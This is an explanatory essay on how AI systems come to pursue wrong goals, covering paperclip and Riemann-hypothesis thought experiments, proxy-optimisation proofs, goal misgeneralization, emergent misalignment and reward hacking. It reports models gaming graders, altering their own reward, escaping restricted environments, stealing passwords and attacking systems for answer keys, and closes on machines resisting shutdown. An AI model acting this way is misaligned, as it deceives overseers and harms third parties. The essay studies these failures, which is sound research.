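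The better-known story takes up only a few sentences of Bostrom's 2003 paper. Programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the whole Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

The machine can cause harm without ill will. Forests, cities and people add nothing to its score, but using the metal in the cities and the land under the forests could raise it a good deal. Its utility function has no maximum, so the machine never reaches a point where it could stop.

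Bostrom's story does little to explain how a real project might fail, because he does not say why able programmers would make such an odd mistake. The story also depends heavily on the AI's power, since Bostrom supposed that the first superintelligence might have no rivals and be able to bring about almost any outcome. If the warehouse agent acquired the same goal, it would place a very large order for steel wire, and the bank would question the payment.

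In the same passage, Bostrom mentions a subtler failure, in which the machine brings about something that people now think they want, but which turns out to be a "false utopia" where things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. He gives no example, but suppose people ask a machine to end loneliness. It provides everyone with a companion who is never busy, bored or cross, and two generations later hardly anyone is willing to put up with other people.

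This case is difficult because some readers will doubt that it would be a loss. Inspectors who checked the companions against the original request would approve of them, whereas anyone could see on the first day that the paperclip machine had gone wrong. The harm also depends on people being unable to go back, since a false utopia they could reverse would only be a failed experiment.

### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

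In the other story, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely the number of primes below any given point follows a smooth estimate. To get more computing power, the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computers and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky told the story in his 2001 book as an example of a failure that people often asked him about, and LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* suggests that the idea may have come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The paperclip maker uses the Earth as raw material for its product, while this AI uses it to build computers to find a proof that itself needs hardly any matter.

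Yudkowsky called this a "subgoal stomp", because the AI pursues a subgoal in a way that undermines the supergoal it was meant to serve. A friendly AI would be proving the theorem only to fulfil people's requests, so killing the person who made the request would defeat its purpose. Yudkowsky compares the mistake to putting on your shoes before your socks. He saw two ways this could happen.

A well-meant instruction can lead to harm if the AI does not plan far enough ahead. It plans only as far as the proof and does not use enough computing power to detect that its plan violates people's rights, or it has too little information about people to predict that they would mind. Yudkowsky proposed an alarm that takes little computing power. Before acting, the AI would count the grams of matter its action affects, and a large number would trigger a much more thorough check of the consequences. The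 warehouse company could require the same check for any order above £50,000.

Yudkowsky expected this kind of error to become rarer as AI improved, because an AI able to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice that destroying it is unfriendly. He also made the testable prediction that if such mistakes were a serious problem, laboratories would see many harmless ones first, so a catastrophe would not surprise anyone.

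Programmers can also cause harm by giving the AI a subgoal as if it were the supergoal. They make proving the theorem its main aim, perhaps its only one. But the programmers want the proof for other purposes. Somebody has to be alive to read it, and nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people for it. The instruction leaves all this out. The AI can foresee in detail that its plan will cause human extinction, but nothing in its goal counts against the plan, so greater intelligence only helps it carry the plan out.

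Yudkowsky thought that doing this outright would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but that milder versions were common, especially among people who wanted to keep AI under control. They saw any dependence on context as a loophole and hoped to close it with a fixed, absolute instruction. He thought this had the opposite effect, because the context they removed explained the instruction's purpose.

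A small amount of this confusion can be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper, describes a case where an agent can wait in an ordinary state, stay at a means, or reach the end that its designers want. Each step spent at the means has a true reward of −1. Reaching the end earns a large reward, but the agent then returns to the ordinary state for a very long time. The paper then supposes that the designers' measure gives the means a twentieth of the credit due to the end.

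For example, if the end is worth 1,000 and the wait lasts 10,000 steps, an agent that keeps returning to the end averages about 0.1 per step. An agent that never leaves the means scores 50 per step on the designers' measure, so an agent trained on that measure stays there forever, even though it actually loses 1 per step. This result depends heavily on the long wait. With a short wait, the agent would go for the end, so the example shows that a slight error can be ruinous but not how often it is.

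### Means instead of ends

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in his 2008 chapter, using politics as his example. In the late nineteenth century, many honest and intelligent people supported communism, which had not yet been tried in the Soviet Union. If they had programmed a powerful AI to establish it, he wrote, they would have been programming "means instead of ends", and he thought the same of any other political system. These people presumably wanted something like prosperity and justice, and communism was their theory of how to get there. An AI that pursued those ends could abandon communism once the evidence went against it, but an AI built to establish communism would have no reason to. Even if a famine followed, communism would still have been established, so the AI would have met its goal.

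This is also one way to arrive at a false utopia, since the people giving the instruction sincerely want what they ask for.

Giving an agent goals instead of specific steps is difficult because steps are easier to check. A manager can verify that every driver took a 45-minute break, but the instruction "no driver should come to harm" leaves the agent to work out what harm is and how to prevent it. A company that states only its goals relies on the agent's judgment, which it may not trust.

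In 2001, Yudkowsky described what he called an ethical injunction, a rule without exceptions. Such a rule makes sense when an AI is more likely to break it by mistake than to break it correctly. His example was a ban on hiding anything from the programmers. If a young AI concluded 100 times that it ought to hide something, and was right five times, the ban would prevent 95 mistakes but miss five opportunities. He insisted that the rule remain a subgoal, with no value of its own, because he could think of circumstances in which a far more intelligent AI ought to conceal something.

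This raises the question of when the AI may stop obeying the rule. A young AI that decides it is intelligent enough to ignore the rule has probably gone wrong already. Yudkowsky suggested letting the rule lapse once the AI was well beyond human intelligence. He argued that a friendly AI, unlike a person, would not be tempted to overrate itself, but he admitted that an AI whose goals had already gone badly wrong would probably not care about the rule.

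### What happens to the things nobody scored

Simple arithmetic can show the mechanism these stories share, which doesn't require superintelligence. Suppose an organisation has ten units of effort to divide between speed, x, and safety, y. The true value of the result is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The organisation puts a machine in charge and scores it on speed alone.

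| Speed x (the score) | Safety y | True value √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The organisation is too slow at the start, so the machine improves matters by moving effort from safety to speed. Up to x = 5 the score and the true value rise together, and anyone comparing the two would conclude that speed is a good measure. Beyond that point, the loss in safety outweighs the gain from each unit of speed. By x = 8 the score has quadrupled, but the true value is back where it began. The last unit, from 9 to 10, lowers the true value by 0.84, more than three times what the organisation gained between the start and x = 5.

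In this example, a weak machine that never gets past x = 5 does only good, while a stronger machine with the same instruction does harm. When the fault lies in the score, early results may therefore look like successes. Yudkowsky predicted that harmless mistakes in the laboratory would give warning. That is reasonable for the machines he was discussing, which don't look far enough ahead, but it may not hold for machines with a faulty score.

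*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose score covers only some of the features of the world that people value. More of any feature is better, other things being equal, but every feature uses up limited resources and has a lowest possible level. The paper proves that if the machine's optimising ever settles in one state, every unscored feature is at its lowest level there. If an unscored feature were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a scored feature, so it would not have finished optimising.

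One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety, and the well-being of the community, but they score the system only on the first two, which are easier to measure. The true value is the sum of all four features, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximises the sum of revenue and engagement, and the other two features cannot go below zero, the scored features each end at about 7.07 and the others at zero. Compared with the best arrangement, the score rises from 10 to 14.1, but the true value falls from 20 to 14.1.

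A stronger theorem shows that optimising any incomplete score eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an unscored feature can fall far enough. The theorem requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that no feasible path lets one feature grow or shrink without limit while overall value stays above a fixed level. It therefore doesn't apply if endless gains in one feature can make up for endless losses in another.

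The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In one example, the true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the resources needed for either one double with each extra unit. A machine scored on happiness alone drives beauty down to zero and happiness up to about 4.25. If the world started with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, the total rises slightly from 4. The condition holds in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone whether people end up worse off.

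Neth also points out that the condition excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level, although scoring the wrong thing can do harm on such a measure too. The speed and safety example uses one of these measures, with a true value that never falls below 3.16, so it illustrates the mechanism but not unlimited loss.

The harm from an incomplete score therefore depends on how low the omitted features can go, and people can often control that. If the law required at least five units of safety, the machine in the example would stop at x = 5, the best possible point, even though its score still left safety out. Some floors are too low to prevent serious harm. The number of people alive cannot fall below zero, but a paperclip maker could kill everyone without crossing that floor. Scarcity also matters, because a machine with effort to spare could raise speed without reducing safety.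 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, at least in theory, a person who keeps changing the score as resources shift can get lasting value from the same kind of machine.

### Would the machine know what people meant?

Critics have long found it absurd that a machine could be able to rebuild the solar system but unable to tell that nobody wanted this. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to value human happiness by recognising it in people's faces, voices and gestures. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill space with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that people easily tell a microscopic smiley face from a happy person, so a far more intelligent machine would not confuse them either.

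Richard Loosemore took the argument further in 2014, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to an imagined AI that is told to make people happy and puts them all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. In this scenario, the AI knows that people are horrified, that its programmers didn't intend this, and that programmers make mistakes, yet it treats its own conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore argued that a system that ignored so much contrary evidence on one matter would do the same on others, and would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

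The usual reply to Loosemore's charge of incoherence is that a machine, like a confidence trickster, may know what people want without acting on it. It can be true both that the programmers did not want an action and that the action produces the most paperclips, and a machine that accepts both has made no error of reasoning. The charge applies to a machine with false beliefs, but a machine may have the wrong goal without having any false beliefs.

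The Riemann story helps show where each side is right. An AI that wants to fulfil people's requests but doesn't look far enough ahead will improve as it understands more, so the objection is right about that AI. Yudkowsky had made much the same point. An AI whose only supergoal is the proof will not improve, because nothing it learns about people's wishes is relevant to that goal. The disagreement is therefore largely about design, particularly whether a machine's growing understanding of people changes what it pursues or only how well it pursues it.

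Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people might not need to define every goal in detail, because they could ask a superintelligence to work out what they really intended. It could even estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. This would deal with clumsy wording. It might also help with false utopias, where people intend exactly what they ask for but would regret it on reflection. But it works only if the machine already has the goal of doing what people mean, so Bostrom still thought the choice of its top goal was of the utmost importance.

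Language models have made his suggestion practical for everyday work. In 2003, a designer could expect to write a machine's goal in code and leave something out. People now give instructions in ordinary words, and a model fills in much of what they leave unsaid. If a manager asks a model to cut a warehouse's costs, it will normally assume that the roof should stay watertight. Hibbard seems to have been right to be confident that machines would learn distinctions that people find obvious.

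Recent evidence also supports the reply to Hibbard and Loosemore. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, taking a security test with its guardrails off, broke into another company's systems to steal the answers. A model capable of that could presumably have explained, if asked, that the testers wanted it to solve the problems itself. Designers once worried about how to tell a machine what they want, but they now have more reason to worry about whether its training will lead it to act on what it has understood.

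### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the right analogy for the full problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The model's explanation of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*).

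Nobody could check that by reading it, but the proof also exists as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, in a wording that experts had already examined, and several separately written programs checked the reasoning. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 parts of the proof passed Lean's core checking program.

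Proving a theorem is one of the easiest goals to state precisely, but even here the measure of success can differ from the goal. "The checker accepts the file" is a proxy for "the theorem is true". Proof checkers contain bugs, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might look for one instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the programmer Joachim Breitner reports that he had not seen any agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still wrote a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof, which brings the measure about as close to the goal as anyone knows how.

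But all those checks apply to the finished proof, not to how the AI arrived at it. The same file would have passed even if the model had hijacked a thousand computers to write it. In the terms of the earlier example, correctness is the only scored feature.

Alpöge's timeline of the advances leading to the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November, and the proof was found without extreme measures. This rules out one reading of Yudkowsky's story, that any machine able to prove the theorem would need, or would take, extreme means to do it. In the story, the problem is so hard that a planet's worth of computers would help, and the AI is able to build them. The problem turned out to be easier than that, and there is no sign that Claude could have built that many computers.

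The more dangerous version of the story is untested, because nobody made proving the theorem Claude's supergoal. Alpöge asked for help with it, as a person might ask a colleague, so the proof was a subgoal of assisting him and kept its surrounding context. Yudkowsky recommended this arrangement in 2001, and its success is mild evidence in his favour. Proving a theorem is also a task that ends. The mathematicians who checked this proof declared "full confidence" after about a day and stopped. But a machine built to maximise its certainty that the proof is correct would always have a use for another computer, because it could run another check.

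Snider (2026) is more hopeful in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*. Claude worked hard on a problem that humans could not solve, and no one has reported that it broke into a mathematics department to look for a solution. Snider also thinks it is lucky that AI became capable of superhuman research before it had broad independence in the real world, because a system that can do such research might now help solve AI safety. One reader replied that this kind of good behaviour may fail the first time a superintelligence has a strong reason to abandon it.

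The evidence on either side is slight. Snider wrote three days after the announcement, too soon for the absence of bad news to mean much. Snider also expected security measures to stop any attempted break-in, so those measures might partly explain the quiet outcome, along with the model's aims. Still, this is one real case of a very capable system pursuing the same goal as in the story, and it went well.

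Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning about capability. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. If so, AI will improve fastest on goals that people can score. Mathematicians could safely score only the proof because very little else was at stake in how Claude found it. In a warehouse or a hospital, much more depends on how an AI reaches its goal, and little of that can be tested as definitely as Lean tests a proof.

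## How can training give a machine a goal that nobody chose?

Training can produce the wrong goal even when the score is right, because engineers choose the examples and rewards but not the rule a machine learns from them. Yudkowsky made this argument in the 2000s against one particular design, and its designer disputed it.

### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) of the University of Wisconsin proposed an alternative to fixed laws for robots. Laws need interpretation, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He suggested that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result permanently into far more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Happiness in the people around such a machine would reinforce its recent behaviour,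 and unhappiness would discourage it.

Hibbard foresaw some of the dangers. He warned against having a machine maximise a single number such as average happiness, because an unhappy person's death can raise the average. If nine people have a happiness of 8 and a tenth has 1, the average is 7.3, and it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies. He wanted the machine to have no interests of its own and to give most attention to the people who need it most, as a mother does with her children.

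Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. His argument applies to any machine that learns from examples, even an intelligent one.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Three squares, each black or white, can form 2³ = 8 different pictures. A rule for sorting these pictures into smiles and non-smiles must classify each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If a trainer labels five of the pictures, each label halves the number of rules that still fit, which leaves eight. All eight match the trainer's labels, but each of the three unlabelled pictures is a smile under four of the rules and a non-smile under the other four. The labels alone give a machine no reason to prefer either classification.

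Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* does the same calculation for black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2 to the power of 65,536 such pictures, and the number of possible rules for classifying them as positive or negative is 2 to the power of that. A trainer can label only a tiny fraction of the pictures, so which rule the machine learns depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others. In Yudkowsky's example, the trainer labels three smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative. The machine later encounters a smiling face built out of molecules, which is unlike anything the trainer labelled. Some rules that fit the labels count it as a smile and others don't.

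Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this by email in June 2006, under the heading *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard protested that a superintelligence would not make such an obvious mistake. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a machine can easily tell two things apart by comparing their pixels, but that sorting them the way someone wants is a different problem. What counts as a smile depends on the purpose of the sorting. He later pointed out that a person sorting paintings might say the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint.

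A huge number of rules can fit the same training examples, so a machine also needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favor some rules over others, to learn the intended one. The size of that number doesn't show how often the bias leads to an unintended rule. The number is also huge for machines that read handwritten addresses, and they usually learn the rule people want.

### The tank detector

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers collect 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They train a neural network on half of the photographs, and it sorts the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tests the network on its own photographs, and the network does no better than chance. The researchers took the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network has learned to recognise cloudy days.

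The tank story is probably untrue. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not find an original source, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 that contradict one another. In one, the network tells American tanks from Russian ones. In another, it relies on the angle of the shadows, because someone photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch. The essay traces the story to a conference in the 1960s, where Edward Fredkin probably asked a question about some early research. Those researchers had chosen their pictures to avoid the problem. The network in a similar story, which recognised wolves by the snow behind them, did exist, but researchers had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

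The story is therefore not evidence of how often networks fail, but it does show why a successful test can mislead. The researchers held back half of their photographs for testing, but those came from the same cloudy and sunny days as the rest. A test can expose a wrong rule only if it includes a case where the wrong rule and the right one give different answers.

### What changes when the machine gains new options

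A bad tank detector only mislabels photographs. Hibbard wanted to use a detector to set a machine's goal, and Yudkowsky argued that a mistake in the detector would then stay hidden until it became dangerous. Suppose the trainers want a machine to make people happy, but it has learned to produce whatever its detector counts as a smile.

While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, for instance by solving their problems. Both goals therefore lead to the same good behaviour, which the trainers reward. As Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in an earlier email in the exchange, a young AI cannot cover the galaxy in tiny smiling faces, so the trainers have no chance to teach it that these don't count.

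Suppose the machine gets 200 smiles from a day of helping people, and then learns to run a factory that could stamp out a million smiling faces a day. The faces make nobody happy, but by the machine's measure the factory is 5,000 times better than helping. If the machine switched to the factory, people would think it had suddenly turned bad, although its goal had not changed.

The trainers would now frown at the AI, but Yudkowsky thought this would come too late, because a vast number of tiny smiling faces would outweigh a few frowns. In his 2008 chapter, he added that people surely could not modify a superhuman AI without its consent.

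Only this last step requires superintelligence. The machine could take the earlier steps with only a printer. If its abilities grow slowly, it prints its first thousand faces while the trainers can still unplug the printer and label the faces as non-smiles. The new labels eliminate one wrong rule, but others may still fit the longer list of examples.

Yudkowsky also argued that the design would fail even with a perfect smile detector, because a powerful machine could force people's faces into a permanent smile. But that is a fault in the instruction, like those in the previous section, because the trainers would have labelled the wrong thing and the machine would have learned exactly what they labelled.

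### Hibbard's answers

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the story of the smiling faces self-contradictory. The previous section dealt with that charge, and Hibbard also had better answers.

Hibbard had proposed reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to do whatever brings it reward, but had not specified the learning algorithm. He thought it unfair to judge the idea by a primitive tank detector. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was general and that Hibbard had named no algorithm that avoided it. Neither could prove his point in 2006, because Hibbard had no learning method that avoided the problem and Yudkowsky had not shown that every method has it.

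In his last email, Hibbard (2006) pointed out that people understand one another because they broadly agree about how to categorize things. Almost everyone agrees, for example, about what a human being is. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for classifying things as people do, although people would still disagree about borderline cases.

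Hibbard had already built this idea into a two-layer design in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004). The first layer learns to recognise people and their happiness, and its reward is the agreement of the people it currently recognises. The second layer learns how to act, and its reward is human happiness as the first layer measures it. The first layer never stops learning, so people could object to the tiny faces on the day they appeared. Hibbard wanted the machine to give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it would not cause years of misery for the sake of a moment's pleasure. It might also keep counting people after they died, at the lowest possible happiness, so that killing unhappy people would never improve its score. By 2006 he had given up the permanent version and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from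 his 2001 paper.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the designs. He suggested that the new machine might make tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" His objection was too dismissive, because the new design lets people correct the rule after hard cases arise, whereas the old one fixed it beforehand. But the new design is circular, because it counts agreement only from those the machine already recognises as people. If that recognition drifted far enough to include the speakers, their chirps would count as agreement. It might also be easier for the part of the machine that acts to change what people call happiness than to make them happy.

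### The coin game

Neither man had a machine to test any of this on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they called the first experimental demonstrations. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

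The reward was correct throughout. In training, getting the coin and going right earned exactly the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it, so success rates can overstate how well an agent has learned to seek the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun, found that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

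Langosco and colleagues also asked which wrong goal the agent had learned, since "go to the wall" and "go right" would explain its behaviour equally well. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, so "go right" was the better description. But the network had a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training process with a correct reward had therefore given the two parts of the network different wrong goals.

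In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave it levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. Training had made collecting keys something close to a goal in itself, although no programmer had mistaken it for one.

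Such an agent is different from one that has broken down. To show this, the researchers calculated how likely a path through a small grid would be if the agent were seeking some square, and how likely if it were following a fixed set of reactions. An agent that reliably walked to where its target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being a goal-seeker. The probability was only 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started somewhere else. This calculation soon becomes impossible in larger worlds, so nobody can use it to check a modern language model.

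When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. These results count against Yudkowsky's view that only deep solutions would help. However, the researchers knew what to vary because they had designed the flaw. The warehouse company would have had to anticipate unstable prices before seeing any.

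Early language models showed milder versions. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which DeepMind's Gopher model evaluated algebraic expressions and could ask for values it didn't know. It asked a question even when it already had every value. The model in the first section that picked up useless keys may be another case. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override that association. These errors wasted a question or a few steps, and it is a stretch to call either tendency a goal.

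### From insecure code to bad advice about everything

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves in general. They fine-tuned a model, which means giving a finished model a short round of further training. In the training examples, an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security holes, which the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The fine-tuned model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment (described in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

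The effect does not depend much on the training data being code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers reproduced the result with 6,000 programming requests, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly greater effect than obviously wrong ones, which makes it harder to remove the harmful examples by reading through the data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models after narrow training on medicine, finance or sport, and found that 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned on 168 prompts from outside the training subject.

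Yudkowsky's point about rules helps explain this. The examples fit the rule "write insecure code", but they also fit "be the sort of assistant that harms its users", and the training seems to have strengthened the broader rule. Betley's team found some evidence for this when they also trained models on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer suggested a bad character, and the team found no general misalignment at the time.

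The bad behaviour can even pass through data that looks meaningless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes a misaligned model that wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Another model trained on the remaining data could still become misaligned.

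But emergent misalignment is only partly a case of training producing a new goal. A model that praises Nazis in one answer and recommends a dangerous medicine in the next may be consistently unpleasant without pursuing any particular result. At least about two-thirds of the answers in the 2026 measurements were not misaligned, which does not look like the steady pursuit of a goal.

### When training rewards cheating

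Training can teach a model bad behaviour without any bad examples if it rewards that behaviour. Developers train language models on many tasks that a program marks automatically, so a model can learn reward hacking, which means getting high marks without doing the task as intended. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that after further training on human feedback, such a model could behave well in some contexts and remain misaligned in others.

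In a larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 sets of tasks from the company's real training that they knew were open to cheating. They named the resulting model Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible example of what ordinary training might produce if a developer did little to prevent cheating.

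Hacker-Opus learned to cheat, and then did far worse things than its training tasks had involved. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to alter its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward that advice. The version of the model that had not yet had this training never made an unauthorised attack. In its written reasoning, Hacker-Opus expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score, and it appeared well behaved when there was no sign of a grader.

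This is the best example so far of a capable system acquiring a goal that its developers did not want. In the coin game, the reward was correct, but both goals earned it equally. Here the marking was faulty and rewarded satisfying the grader over doing the task whenever the two conflicted. Better marking would therefore help, although Qi and colleagues expect cheating to become harder to prevent as models get more capable.

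Besides rewards, the documents a model is trained on can influence its behavior. In preliminary experiments reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it. The model then cheated more or less than before, depending on the documents.

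With so many influences, even the developer may be unable to say where a behaviour came from. In 2026 Anthropic examined why Claude Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded, through biased reasoning, that the real internet was a simulation during a security exercise. It searched its training data and found similar reasoning in some training runs, but this reasoning did not become more frequent as training went on. Anthropic could not identify a single cause, but it found that adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour made such reasoning rarer.

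### Remedies that hide the problem

Developers have tried mixing the bad examples with many good ones, and training on good examples afterwards. In a third method, inoculation prompting, they state in the training tasks that the bad behaviour is allowed. A model that cheats with permission is less likely to learn that it is a cheat. Anthropic has used this method in training its released models.

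Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that all three methods reduce or remove emergent misalignment in the usual tests. They then changed the test questions to resemble the bad examples. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were poisoned fish dishes and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. Fish plays the same role here as clouds in the tank story, so a test that never mentions the sea would not reveal the problem.

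The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the usual test, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the researchers asked for answers written as Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was 22.3% when insecure code made up only a fifth of the mixture. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation still gave misaligned answers to prompts resembling code. Inoculation also left triggers. The permission itself could bring back the misalignment, and so could an instruction with a similar form but the opposite meaning.

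The remedies are still useful because they also lower the rate of bad answers when a trigger is present. Inoculation works better when a model trains on answers it wrote itself, or when the training examples include reasoning, but neither change removes the problem.

### Are the experiments too artificial?

Researchers deliberately supplied the poisonous recipes and insecure code, and Dubiński and colleagues call their own work small-scale and artificial. They argue, however, that bad examples do get into real training data, by accident or sabotage, and are always mixed with good ones, as they were in their experiments. The Hacker-Opus experiment was less artificial because its tasks came from real training, although the trainers chose tasks that were open to cheating.

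Another objection is that the changes are shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data and is much more brittle than earlier work implied. Differences in answer length mostly explained why a handful of good examples at first seemed to correct it almost at once. When the researchers made the lengths equal, they could repeatedly make a model misaligned and then correct it.

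That result weakens the claim that bad training permanently changes a model's character, but it is not very reassuring, because the good behaviour was no more permanent than the bad. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) accepts that several quick cures exist but still considers the effect a problem, partly because it gives malicious people an easy way to corrupt a model. The poisoned recipes are another reason to doubt quick cures, because a researcher who tests a model with only the usual questions may declare it cured when its misalignment now appears only under certain conditions.

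### How well the 2006 argument has held up

The coin game confirms the early steps of Yudkowsky's argument. A correct reward can produce a skilled agent with the wrong goal, and its trainers may see no sign of this until circumstances change. The work on conditional misalignment confirms the lesson of the tank story, though the story is probably false.

Yudkowsky was less convincing about what intelligence could do. In his second reply to Hibbard, he wrote that even a planet-sized network would have made the tank detector's mistake if it had learned from the same photographs. Developers instead trained language models on human writing, which provides far richer examples and contains much of the consensus that Hibbard was counting on. The models learned to classify most things as people do, but this did not determine what goals they would pursue. In one simulation, Hacker-Opus described a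 target outside the exercise as real and attacked it anyway.

No one has tested the final step, in which a machine behaves well while weak and then becomes too powerful to correct. The researchers moved a coin or mentioned fish, and none of their machines became that powerful. Qi and colleagues found no sign that Hacker-Opus tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond its current task. A model whose only goal is a good mark on its current task has little obvious reason to resist later retraining.

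## Why would a machine with a harmless goal resist being switched off or gather resources?

A machine with a long-term goal has a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The warehouse agent, for example, cannot keep next year's costs low if the company has replaced it by then. Hacker-Opus seemed to aim only for a good mark on its current task, so it would not have had this reason.

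Money, computing power and information are useful for almost any goal. Machines with very different goals could therefore all come into conflict with people over resources and over being switched off.

### Yudkowsky's early version

Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that convergent subgoals will appear even if nobody designs them in. His main example was becoming more effective. He didn't think a machine had to value its own survival to keep itself running. Its goals would be served by a future that contained something effective that shared them, and staying on is a simple way to ensure that, though another equally effective machine with the same goals would do just as well.

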